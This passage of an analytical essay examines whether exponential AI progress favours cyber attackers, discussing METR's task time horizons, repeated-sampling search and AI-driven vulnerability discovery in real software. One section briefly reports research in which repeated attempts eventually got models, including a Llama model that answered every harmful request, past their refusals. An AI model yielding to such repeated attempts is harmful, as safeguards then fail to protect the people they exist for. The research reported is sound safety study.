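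Finally, the measure must connect to dates. To get dates from curves of rising capability and defensive spending, someone must identify the capability level at which a particular attack becomes affordable and the point at which a particular target is safe. AISI's comparison can date when anyone can download a model with a given skill. Working out an exposure window also requires knowing what an attack with that skill costs and when the hospital or water utility at risk will have its defence in place.

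## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress with a definite doubling time. It expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time, which is measured on a ratio scale. Many claims that AI capability grows exponentially are based on it, including the one by O'Neill and colleagues.

### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as guessing which of four files contains a password. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. One of these, a 56-minute task, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about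 eight hours each.

People with relevant skills made more than 800 timed attempts, spending 2,529 hours in all. METR treats the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and a program marks the results. For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50 per cent, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is where the same curve passes through 80 per cent, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be about a fifth as long. On such a curve, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

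The curve has the same shape as the one used for Epoch AI's index, but METR measures task length by timing, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

The horizon is the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate, as one of the original paper's main authors stresses in a January 2026 note for METR. People often misread it as how long a model can work on its own, but models usually finish much sooner than people do.

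### The trend since 2019

Horizons doubled about every seven months across the 13 models in the original study, which were released between 2019 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released at the end of that period, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Growth seemed to have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only a handful of models.

METR revised the task set in January 2026, adding long tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

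No such slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, again equivalent to tenfold growth per year.

The update also included work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. But a handful of grades is too few to calculate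 a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### How small gains become doublings

Scores on many tests rise by equal steps while the time horizon doubles. A simple calculation shows how both can happen at once. Suppose that a task consists of *n* steps, that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The model then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, and the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

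$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

where *ε* is the error rate, 1 − *p*. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the horizon is 69 steps. With 99.5 per cent it is 138, and with 99.9 per cent it is 693. An improvement from 99 to 99.5 per cent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the tasks that the model can complete.

If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, with exponent *q*, then the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power *q*, so it grows exponentially whenever compute does. The table gives an invented example in which each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of getting a step right.

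| Compute | Accuracy per step | Gain in points | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | | 7 |
| 10 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 19 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.8 | 169 |

The accuracy column follows the top of an ordinary S-curve, where returns seem to be running out, but the horizon roughly triples with each row.

The known scaling laws are too weak to explain METR's trend in this way. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the time horizon must grow as compute to the power of about 0.5 to match the old seven-month doubling, and to the power of 1 to match the recent pace. Pretraining loss above its floor shrinks with an exponent of only about 0.15, which would double the horizon every two years. The errors that spoil long tasks must therefore have become rarer much faster than errors in predicting text.

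One likely reason is that models have learned to repair their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In the calculation above, repairing an error has the same effect as not making it. A model that errs on 1 per cent of steps but repairs half of its errors has a horizon of 138 steps. Repairing nine in ten would raise its horizon to 693 steps at the same error rate.

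In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the compounding argument. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total is purely a failure of execution. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn.

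However, the accuracy per step fell as the work went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did, and GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps. The formula with a fixed *p* therefore overstates how many steps older models could complete. These results also suggest that reasoning lengthened horizons so much because it stopped one mistake from leading to the next.

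### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, its success rate declines as a radioactive substance does:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50 per cent horizon *h* is then a half-life. A model with a one-hour horizon completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80 per cent horizon is about a third of *h*, and the 99 per cent horizon is one sixty-ninth of *h*.

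METR observed in 2025 that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require, which supports this picture.

The measured horizons only roughly fit the formula for a constant failure rate, which predicts that a model's 50 per cent horizon is 3.1 times its 80 per cent horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 5.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of almost 11.

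Variation among tasks could explain the discrepancy. If some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI than others, a model fails the hard ones early and keeps succeeding at the easy ones, so its success rate drops quickly at first and then slowly. Ord noticed that people's success rates decline more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts, perhaps because people are better at recovering from errors. His formula is a useful first approximation, but its predictions for 99 per cent reliability go far beyond what METR has measured.

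### What slower compute growth would do

If the horizon depends on compute through a power law, a slowdown in compute should slow the doublings. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out by how much. They assume that the horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. New ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to that growth, and the result is

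$$\frac{d \ln Y}{dt} = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \frac{d \ln C}{dt}$$

*C* is now the total compute for research and training, and *γ* is the exponent that links the horizon to effective compute. The ratio *λ*/*β* measures how much algorithmic progress each increase in experiments yields (this *β* is unrelated to the one in METR's curve). If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon's growth rate halves too, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

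Whitfill and colleagues argue that *γ* is constant because horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, which on their assumptions is possible only if a power law links them. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. A single exponent fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not regard this check as decisive.

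They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, the delay would be seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown.

Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the formula. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6. Under this model, the logarithm of compute would have to grow nearly twice as fast as before to explain that change, but Epoch AI's figures show steady growth in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues say they leave out research done by AI, which is METR's main explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. If that explanation is right, a slowdown in compute would delay long horizons by less than they calculate, at least while AI labour can make up for experiments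 that labs lack the compute to run.

### Whether the doublings come from the human times

A rival explanation attributes the exponential growth to the human times rather than to the models. METR's original tasks range from one second to about 30 hours, a factor of 108,000, or nearly 17 doublings. Suppose that the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, and that a model solves every task shorter than its horizon and no others. If *S* is the percentage of tasks it solves,

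$$h = 1\ \text{second} \times 2^{\,16.7 \times S/100}$$

Each 6-point gain in score then doubles the horizon. If scores rise by 20 points a year, the horizon grows exponentially even though the scores grow linearly.

METR's later estimates put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about two and a half months afterwards, at 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so measured in minutes, Anthropic made more progress in one release than the whole field had made since 2019. On the formula above, the same step is worth about 8 points.

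METR's staff warned against taking the jump literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's abilities ended. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace.

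Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, had predicted a month before the release that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra treats the result as a sign that the forecast was too low, but doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either. This seems the right way to read a noisy measurement well above the trend.

The oddity proves little, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole earlier history. Counted in doublings, Opus 4.6 advanced by 1.3, while the field had advanced by about nine from GPT-3.5, at 30 seconds, to Opus 4.5. The comparison in minutes is a reason not to measure researchers' progress in minutes.

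METR's choice of tasks does not create the trend, and the rival explanation goes too far if it implies otherwise. Adding a hundred ten-second tasks would raise every modern model's score, but it would hardly change the task length at which the model fails half the time. Measured in hours of human work, the length of tasks that models can complete really is growing exponentially. Whether those hours are a good guide to anything else depends on what makes long tasks long and how accurately METR has timed them.

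### Errors in the human times

If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, all horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the variation in people's speed would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47 per cent.

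An error that grows with task length would matter more. Suppose the true times are proportional to the recorded times raised to the power 0.8, so that a task recorded as ten times as long is really 6.3 times as long. The horizon would still grow exponentially, but its doubling time would be 4.5 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar error in the opposite direction. If METR's more skilled workers attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical worker, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR reports.

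The human timings are also least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for measuring current models. In the January 2026 revision, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on contrived problems. Kwa and colleagues had already listed many of the ways their tasks differ from real work. For example, a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

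In response to criticism that its tasks are artificial, METR rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is better evidence for how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing than for what that length is at any given time. It doesn't show how well models perform, or how fast they improve, on work messier than any of the tasks METR rated.

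### Exponential, faster or S-shaped

The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted in February 2026 makes a prediction that later models can test. Their formula for the horizon at date *d* is

$$h(d) = \frac{H_{\max}}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

The curve is steepest where the exponent is zero and *h* is half of *H*ₘₐₓ. The ceiling is therefore twice the horizon at this turning point, which Ge and colleagues place on 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, from April of that year, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and Grok 4, from July, had one of 110 minutes. The curve differs from the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, so it must have been near 100 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

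| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | about 960 minutes | 4.8 |

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the figure for Mythos Preview and notes METR's warning that measurements at this level are noisy. Noise does not explain why the S-curve fails to fit, because even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, is well above the curve's ceiling.

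The curve matched the old data so well and failed so soon because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising the squared error in minutes. A model with a horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing to this error, so the half-dozen best models from late 2024 and 2025 determined the curve's shape, and their horizons happened to rise in nearly equal steps. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the early models as much weight as the late ones.

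Ge and colleagues also proposed a version that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. In this version, base models passed their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. A series of such curves can look like one exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving. This is a reasonable explanation of how exponential trends persist in many fields, and the results from early 2026 models do not rule it out. But METR's update came five months after the second turning point and still showed exponential growth on tasks that a program can grade. Either reasoning has more room to improve than the fit suggested, or another technology is now driving the growth.

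It is harder to tell whether the growth is a steady exponential or something faster. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in early 2026, used Bayesian statistics to fit four shapes to the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line, a curve that bends upwards, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts diverged. METR's later results count against an early levelling-off, but they don't show whether the doubling time has settled at 3.6 months or is still falling.

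For forecasts, the doubling time matters more than the exact horizon of today's best model. The horizon must double 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Starting from Opus 4.6, that would take until spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and until spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months. Kwa and colleagues originally expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

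### Success rates and real work

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low threshold, that reliability is the models' main weakness, and that METR has no data on 95 or 99 per cent success. METR's 80 per cent horizons grow about as fast as its 50 per cent horizons but are much shorter. They may be even shorter than METR reports, because the Bayesian reanalysis estimates that the published figures are about ten times too high.

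In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares the 80 per cent horizon with the use of AI inside AI companies. Naam calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark figures are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict, and concludes that the gap between graphs and reality is widening.

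Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths describe skilled people who are new to the material, while the companies' estimates describe staff who know their own systems. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors and regular maintainers fix the same problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times. Adjusting for this would reduce Naam's gaps to between twofold and eightfold. Naam also partly extrapolates the benchmark figures, deriving them from capability scores with the rule that five ECI points double the 80 per cent horizon.

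The rest may reflect failures unrelated to length. Suppose that 15 per cent of real tasks fail regardless of length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks, and that a constant failure rate applies to the others. The 50 per cent horizon then falls by about a quarter, and the 80 per cent horizon by almost three quarters. If 20 per cent of tasks fail regardless of length, the 80 per cent horizon is zero, however capable the model is. Naam's figure is higher than OpenAI's because it adjusts for such failures, but it remains very sensitive to the size of the adjustment.

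OpenAI's success rates show faster progress than Naam's comparison suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents therefore succeeded more often in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. This means the horizon at a success rate of about 25 per cent more than doubled in seven months, without assuming any particular curve relating success rate to task length. The conclusion does assume that the tasks stayed comparable, which is uncertain when researchers choose what to delegate.

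Both findings can be true, because average task length is a poor guide to success in a workplace. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over a nine-hour job and expect it done. The internal figures show a lower level of performance, but not that exponential growth has stopped.

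### Comparing attack and defence

The outpacing argument needs a measure that can be used to predict dates, bears on whether attacks succeed, and applies to both attackers and defenders. The time horizon is best at the first of these. An attack that takes a skilled person 40 hours comes within a model's reach at about the time the horizon, at whatever success rate the attacker needs, passes 40 hours. Errors in the human times shift that date by a limited amount. An error of a factor of 2.3, for example, is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. That is small for a forecast of AI progress, but open-weight models have lately trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, so defenders could lose most of their time to prepare.

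METR's tasks are less informative about whether an attack would succeed, because they contain no opponent and few of them penalize mistakes. An intruder who sets off an alarm may be shut out before finishing the attack, so a model's horizon against a defended network could be far shorter than its horizon on programming tasks. Other researchers have estimated horizons for cyberattack tasks alone, and those estimates are more relevant.

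Attackers and defenders can use the same models, and each doubling of the horizon lengthens both the attacks and the repairs that a model can complete. Growth in the horizon favours attackers only where the two sides differ, for instance in how reliable they need the model to be. A criminal may accept 50 per cent success, while a hospital that lets a model change its live systems may want 99 per cent. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, the 99 per cent horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50 per cent horizon, or about six doublings behind. If horizons at both success rates double every 3.6 months, attackers could then use AI for jobs of a given length about 22 months before the hospital could.

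That is an extreme case, because defenders can often test a repair before they install it, and attackers also need reliability inside a monitored network. Still, the calculation counts against the outpacing argument in one respect, because faster exponential growth shortens the delay between what attackers and defenders can do with a model. When the horizon doubled every seven months, the same six doublings took 43 months. Faster growth does not shorten the work that hospital staff must still do themselves, such as approving a repair or taking equipment out of use to install it.

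## The number of attempts attackers and defenders can make

The time horizon measures the length of job a model can complete in one attempt, but an attacker with more computing power can also make more attempts. *Search breadth* is the number of attempts or candidate solutions that someone can try on a problem. As a count, it has a ratio scale, and it grows exponentially whenever the available computing capacity does. The world's capacity for running AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year.

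### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 1 per cent, 69 attempts give an even chance of success and 300 give a 95 per cent chance. In general, an even chance takes about 0.69/*p* attempts, so a flaw that is a tenth as likely to be found on each attempt takes ten times as many.

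If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, a searcher has a 1 per cent chance of finding it with 1,000 attempts, about 10 per cent with 10,000 and 63 per cent with 100,000, and will almost certainly find it with a million. If the number of attempts grows tenfold a year, a searcher who starts with 1,000 goes from a 1 per cent chance to near certainty in three years.

### Flaws that differ in difficulty

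Now imagine a program with 600 flaws that differ in *p*. A hundred have a chance between 0.1 and 1 of turning up in any one attempt, another hundred have a chance between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on through six powers of ten, down to one in a million. The expected number of flaws found is the sum of the separate chances:

$$N(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{600}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \approx 100\log_{10}k + 25$$

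The approximation holds between about 10 and 100,000 attempts.

| Attempts | Flaws found | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | |
| 10 | 127 | 84 |
| 100 | 225 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 325 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 425 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 521 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 590 | 70 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts finds about 100 more flaws, mostly those with *p* near 1/*k*, because the searcher has already found the easier flaws and would need more attempts to find the harder ones. This is Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, applied to attempts instead of hours of research. If search breadth grows 4.6-fold a year, the searcher finds about 66 more flaws every year, so exponential growth in attempts produces linear growth in the total number of flaws found.

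Language models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models try each problem up to 10,000 times and measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On a set of real programming problems, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt per problem and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent.

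Repetition cannot help if *p* is effectively zero. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000, but eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of them. Within a family, the curves of problems solved against attempts had similar shapes and differed mainly by a sideways shift, so using a better model had the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a constant. On the invented program, multiplying every small *p* by ten has nearly the same effect as making ten times as many attempts. If the model improved exponentially, the number of discoveries would then also grow linearly.

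Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why these curves rise so slowly. On any single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which they confirmed on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to make models answer. Averaged over all problems, however, success follows a power law:

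$$-\log(\text{average success}) \approx a k^{-b}$$

The difference comes from the few problems with a tiny *p*, which stay unsolved long after the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this power law appears when the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p* raised to the power *b* − 1. If *b* is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of problems still unsolved. The 600 flaws are the limiting case where *b* is 0, with no *p* below one in a million. One Llama model had no such tail of hard cases. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

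### What searches of real software find

Before language models, the main tool for searching for bugs on a large scale was the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of partly random inputs and waits for a crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. They estimated what more machines would achieve by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines coordinate without overhead, so the real returns would be worse.

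Finding each further flaw in the same time took exponentially more machines. On a set of 25 programs that each contained a known flaw, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the number of flaws found. Finding the same flaws faster took only a proportional increase, so doubling the machines halved the time. The time fell from 5 hours 40 minutes with one machine to under a minute with 512.

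Böhme and Falk give the example of Google running its fuzzers on 25,000 machines until they find nothing new. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would find at most five more. The same result makes it risky to leave a known flaw unfixed, because an attacker with many more machines can quickly find a flaw that took great effort to find last year.

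AI agents also tend to find the same easy flaws on each attempt. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an AI system tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system. It reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in another, or 63 different flaws in total. If every flaw had been equally hard, two such runs would have covered about 79. A third run on the remaining flaws added one, and further runs added none.

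*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on longer searches for unknown flaws. Seven models searched 12 components of the Windows kernel in compiled form, without source code or hints. Each model could write 3 million tokens per component, and for each flaw it reported, it had to supply a program that used the flaw to crash the system. The table shows the number of different flaws that three of the models found with each successive million tokens per component.

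| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | Third as share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | 195% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | 29% |

Under logarithmic returns, a search should find 58 per cent as many flaws in its third million as in its second, since log(3/2) is 0.58 times log 2. The rates at which Grok and DeepSeek found flaws fell faster than that, though their counts are small, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sped up. One plausible reason is that a single agent can use what it has learned about a component later in a long search, so its attempts aren't independent. Logarithmic returns are therefore a reasonable default for repeating the same search, but they don't limit what a better searcher can do with more time. Sol's 116 flaws cost $4,318 and DeepSeek's 19 cost $208.

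Extra effort helped less with business-logic flaws, where software runs normally but lets someone do what they shouldn't. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) raised the limits on time and money for ten such tasks. Eight runs succeeded, 131 failed, and model refusals blocked another 21. Five of the eight successes had stayed within the old limits, and seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved.

### Searching and checking

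More attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Brown and colleagues had one model try each problem in a mathematics set 100 times and then 10,000 times. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. But when they used standard methods to pick one answer per problem, such as taking the most common one, accuracy rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

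Searches for flaws scale well partly because a crash is easy to check, but most suspected flaws are wrong. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that found 36 of 40 flaws from a US government competition, and its checking stage accepted 96 suspected flaws and rejected 938. Checking also becomes more important as the easy flaws run out. All 18 reports Grok submitted in its first million tokens per component were valid and new, but only 1 of the 12 it submitted in the last million was.

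Many flaws never cause a crash. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks used an AI system called NOVA to find 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Only 8 per cent were types that fuzzers handle well. Recognising most of the others, such as a flaw that lets a user open someone else's files, requires working out what the code was meant to do.

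An attacker can usually check an attack easily, by installing a copy of the target software, running the attack and seeing whether it works. Defenders have a harder check to make, because a repair has to stop every version of the attack. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI models attack and repair software with unpublished flaws. After a repair had stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, although the tests were not independent.

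It is harder still to show that no flaws remain. If *n* independent attempts find nothing, a defender can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*, because

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

An attacker who makes another *n* attempts could then still have up to a 95 per cent chance of finding something. To bring that limit down to 3 per cent, the defender must search 100 times as much as the attacker. No general method can determine for every program whether flaws remain, since no procedure can decide even whether an arbitrary program will stop. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) connects this result to the cost of finding flaws.

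Defenders must also repair the flaws they find and get users to install the repairs. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's repair work as a queue, in which staff get worse at sorting reports when they have too many. Faster discovery alone did not protect the simulated company, because it could still repair only a limited number of flaws.

### Anderson's case for the attacker

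In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that attackers would win even against far richer defenders. In his example, Windows 2000 has 1 million bugs, and each takes a tester 1 billion hours on average to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, has 1,000 hours a year to look for a way into a British Army computer. Brian, who defends it, has 10 million hours a year.

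Paddy finds one bug in a year, since 1,000 hours times a million bugs divided by a billion hours is 1. At the stated rates, Brian finds about 10,000 bugs in the same year, so he has a 1 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson makes an arithmetical slip and gives 100,000 bugs and a 10 per cent chance, which would require Brian to have 100 million hours a year. The correction strengthens the argument, because Brian has 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times in 100.

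The result depends on every bug being equally hard to find, so that "different testers find different bugs". If bugs differ in difficulty, both sides tend to find the easy ones. Let an attacker make *A* attempts and a defender *D* attempts on the program with 600 flaws, and suppose that the defender fixes everything the search turns up. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds is

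$$U = N(A+D) - N(D) \approx 100\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{A}{D}\right)$$

| Attacker's attempts | Defender's attempts | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 325 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 425 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 325 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 425 | 104 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 127 | 0.004 |

The last row uses Paddy and Brian's ratio of 10,000 to 1. At that ratio, the attacker finds 127 flaws and has about a 1 in 250 chance of finding any that the defender missed.

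A smaller advantage protects the defender less than it seems to. A defender who makes ten times as many attempts as the attacker finds about 99 per cent of the flaws the attacker finds, but misses four, and the attacker needs only one. For the attacker to have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding any flaw the defender missed, the defender needs about 400 times as many attempts as the attacker.

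The equal-effort rows also differ from Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, in which the number of such flaws rises and then falls to zero as both sides invest more. In these rows, the number stays at 30 until the searches begin to exhaust the hardest flaws. The eventual advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe find for defenders arrives much later if difficulty spans many powers of ten.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

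On Anderson's assumptions, two searchers almost never find the same bug. In the varied program, two searchers who each make 1,000 attempts have about 91 per cent of their finds in common. Real rates of rediscovery fall between these extremes.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7 per cent of the flaws in their data had been reported by more than one party, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for its Android phone software. These figures are probably too low, because people rarely report a flaw once a fix is public.

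Duplicate bug reports seem to be more common now that many people search with similar AI models. Douglas Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reports that the developers of Samba, a file-sharing program, receive "maybe a third of valid security bugs" more than once. PentesterLab (2026) describes an automated bug hunter whose 126 finds included 35 duplicates. Clemens Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, concludes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else can ask a model the same question.

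Repeated searches by one model support the case in which some flaws are easier to find than others. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol through the Windows components 11 times with different tools. It made 324 finds that still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer, but these came from only 125 distinct flaws. If all flaws had been extremely and equally hard to find, nearly all 324 finds would have been of different flaws.

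Different models overlap less. In the comparison of seven models, only 16 of the 70 distinct flaws that still worked on the newer version were reported by more than one model. The models often examined the same code but reported different flaws. For 77 of the 110 finds behind those 70 flaws, another model had already examined the function at fault but never reported a flaw there. In a smaller study by the security company Echo, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, 100 of the 121 potential flaws were reported by only one model. However, many of the 121 may not be real flaws, and each model ran only once. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's findings can vary between runs. In five identical scans, models consistently repeated findings that a conventional tool had also made, but half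 of their other 161 findings appeared only once.

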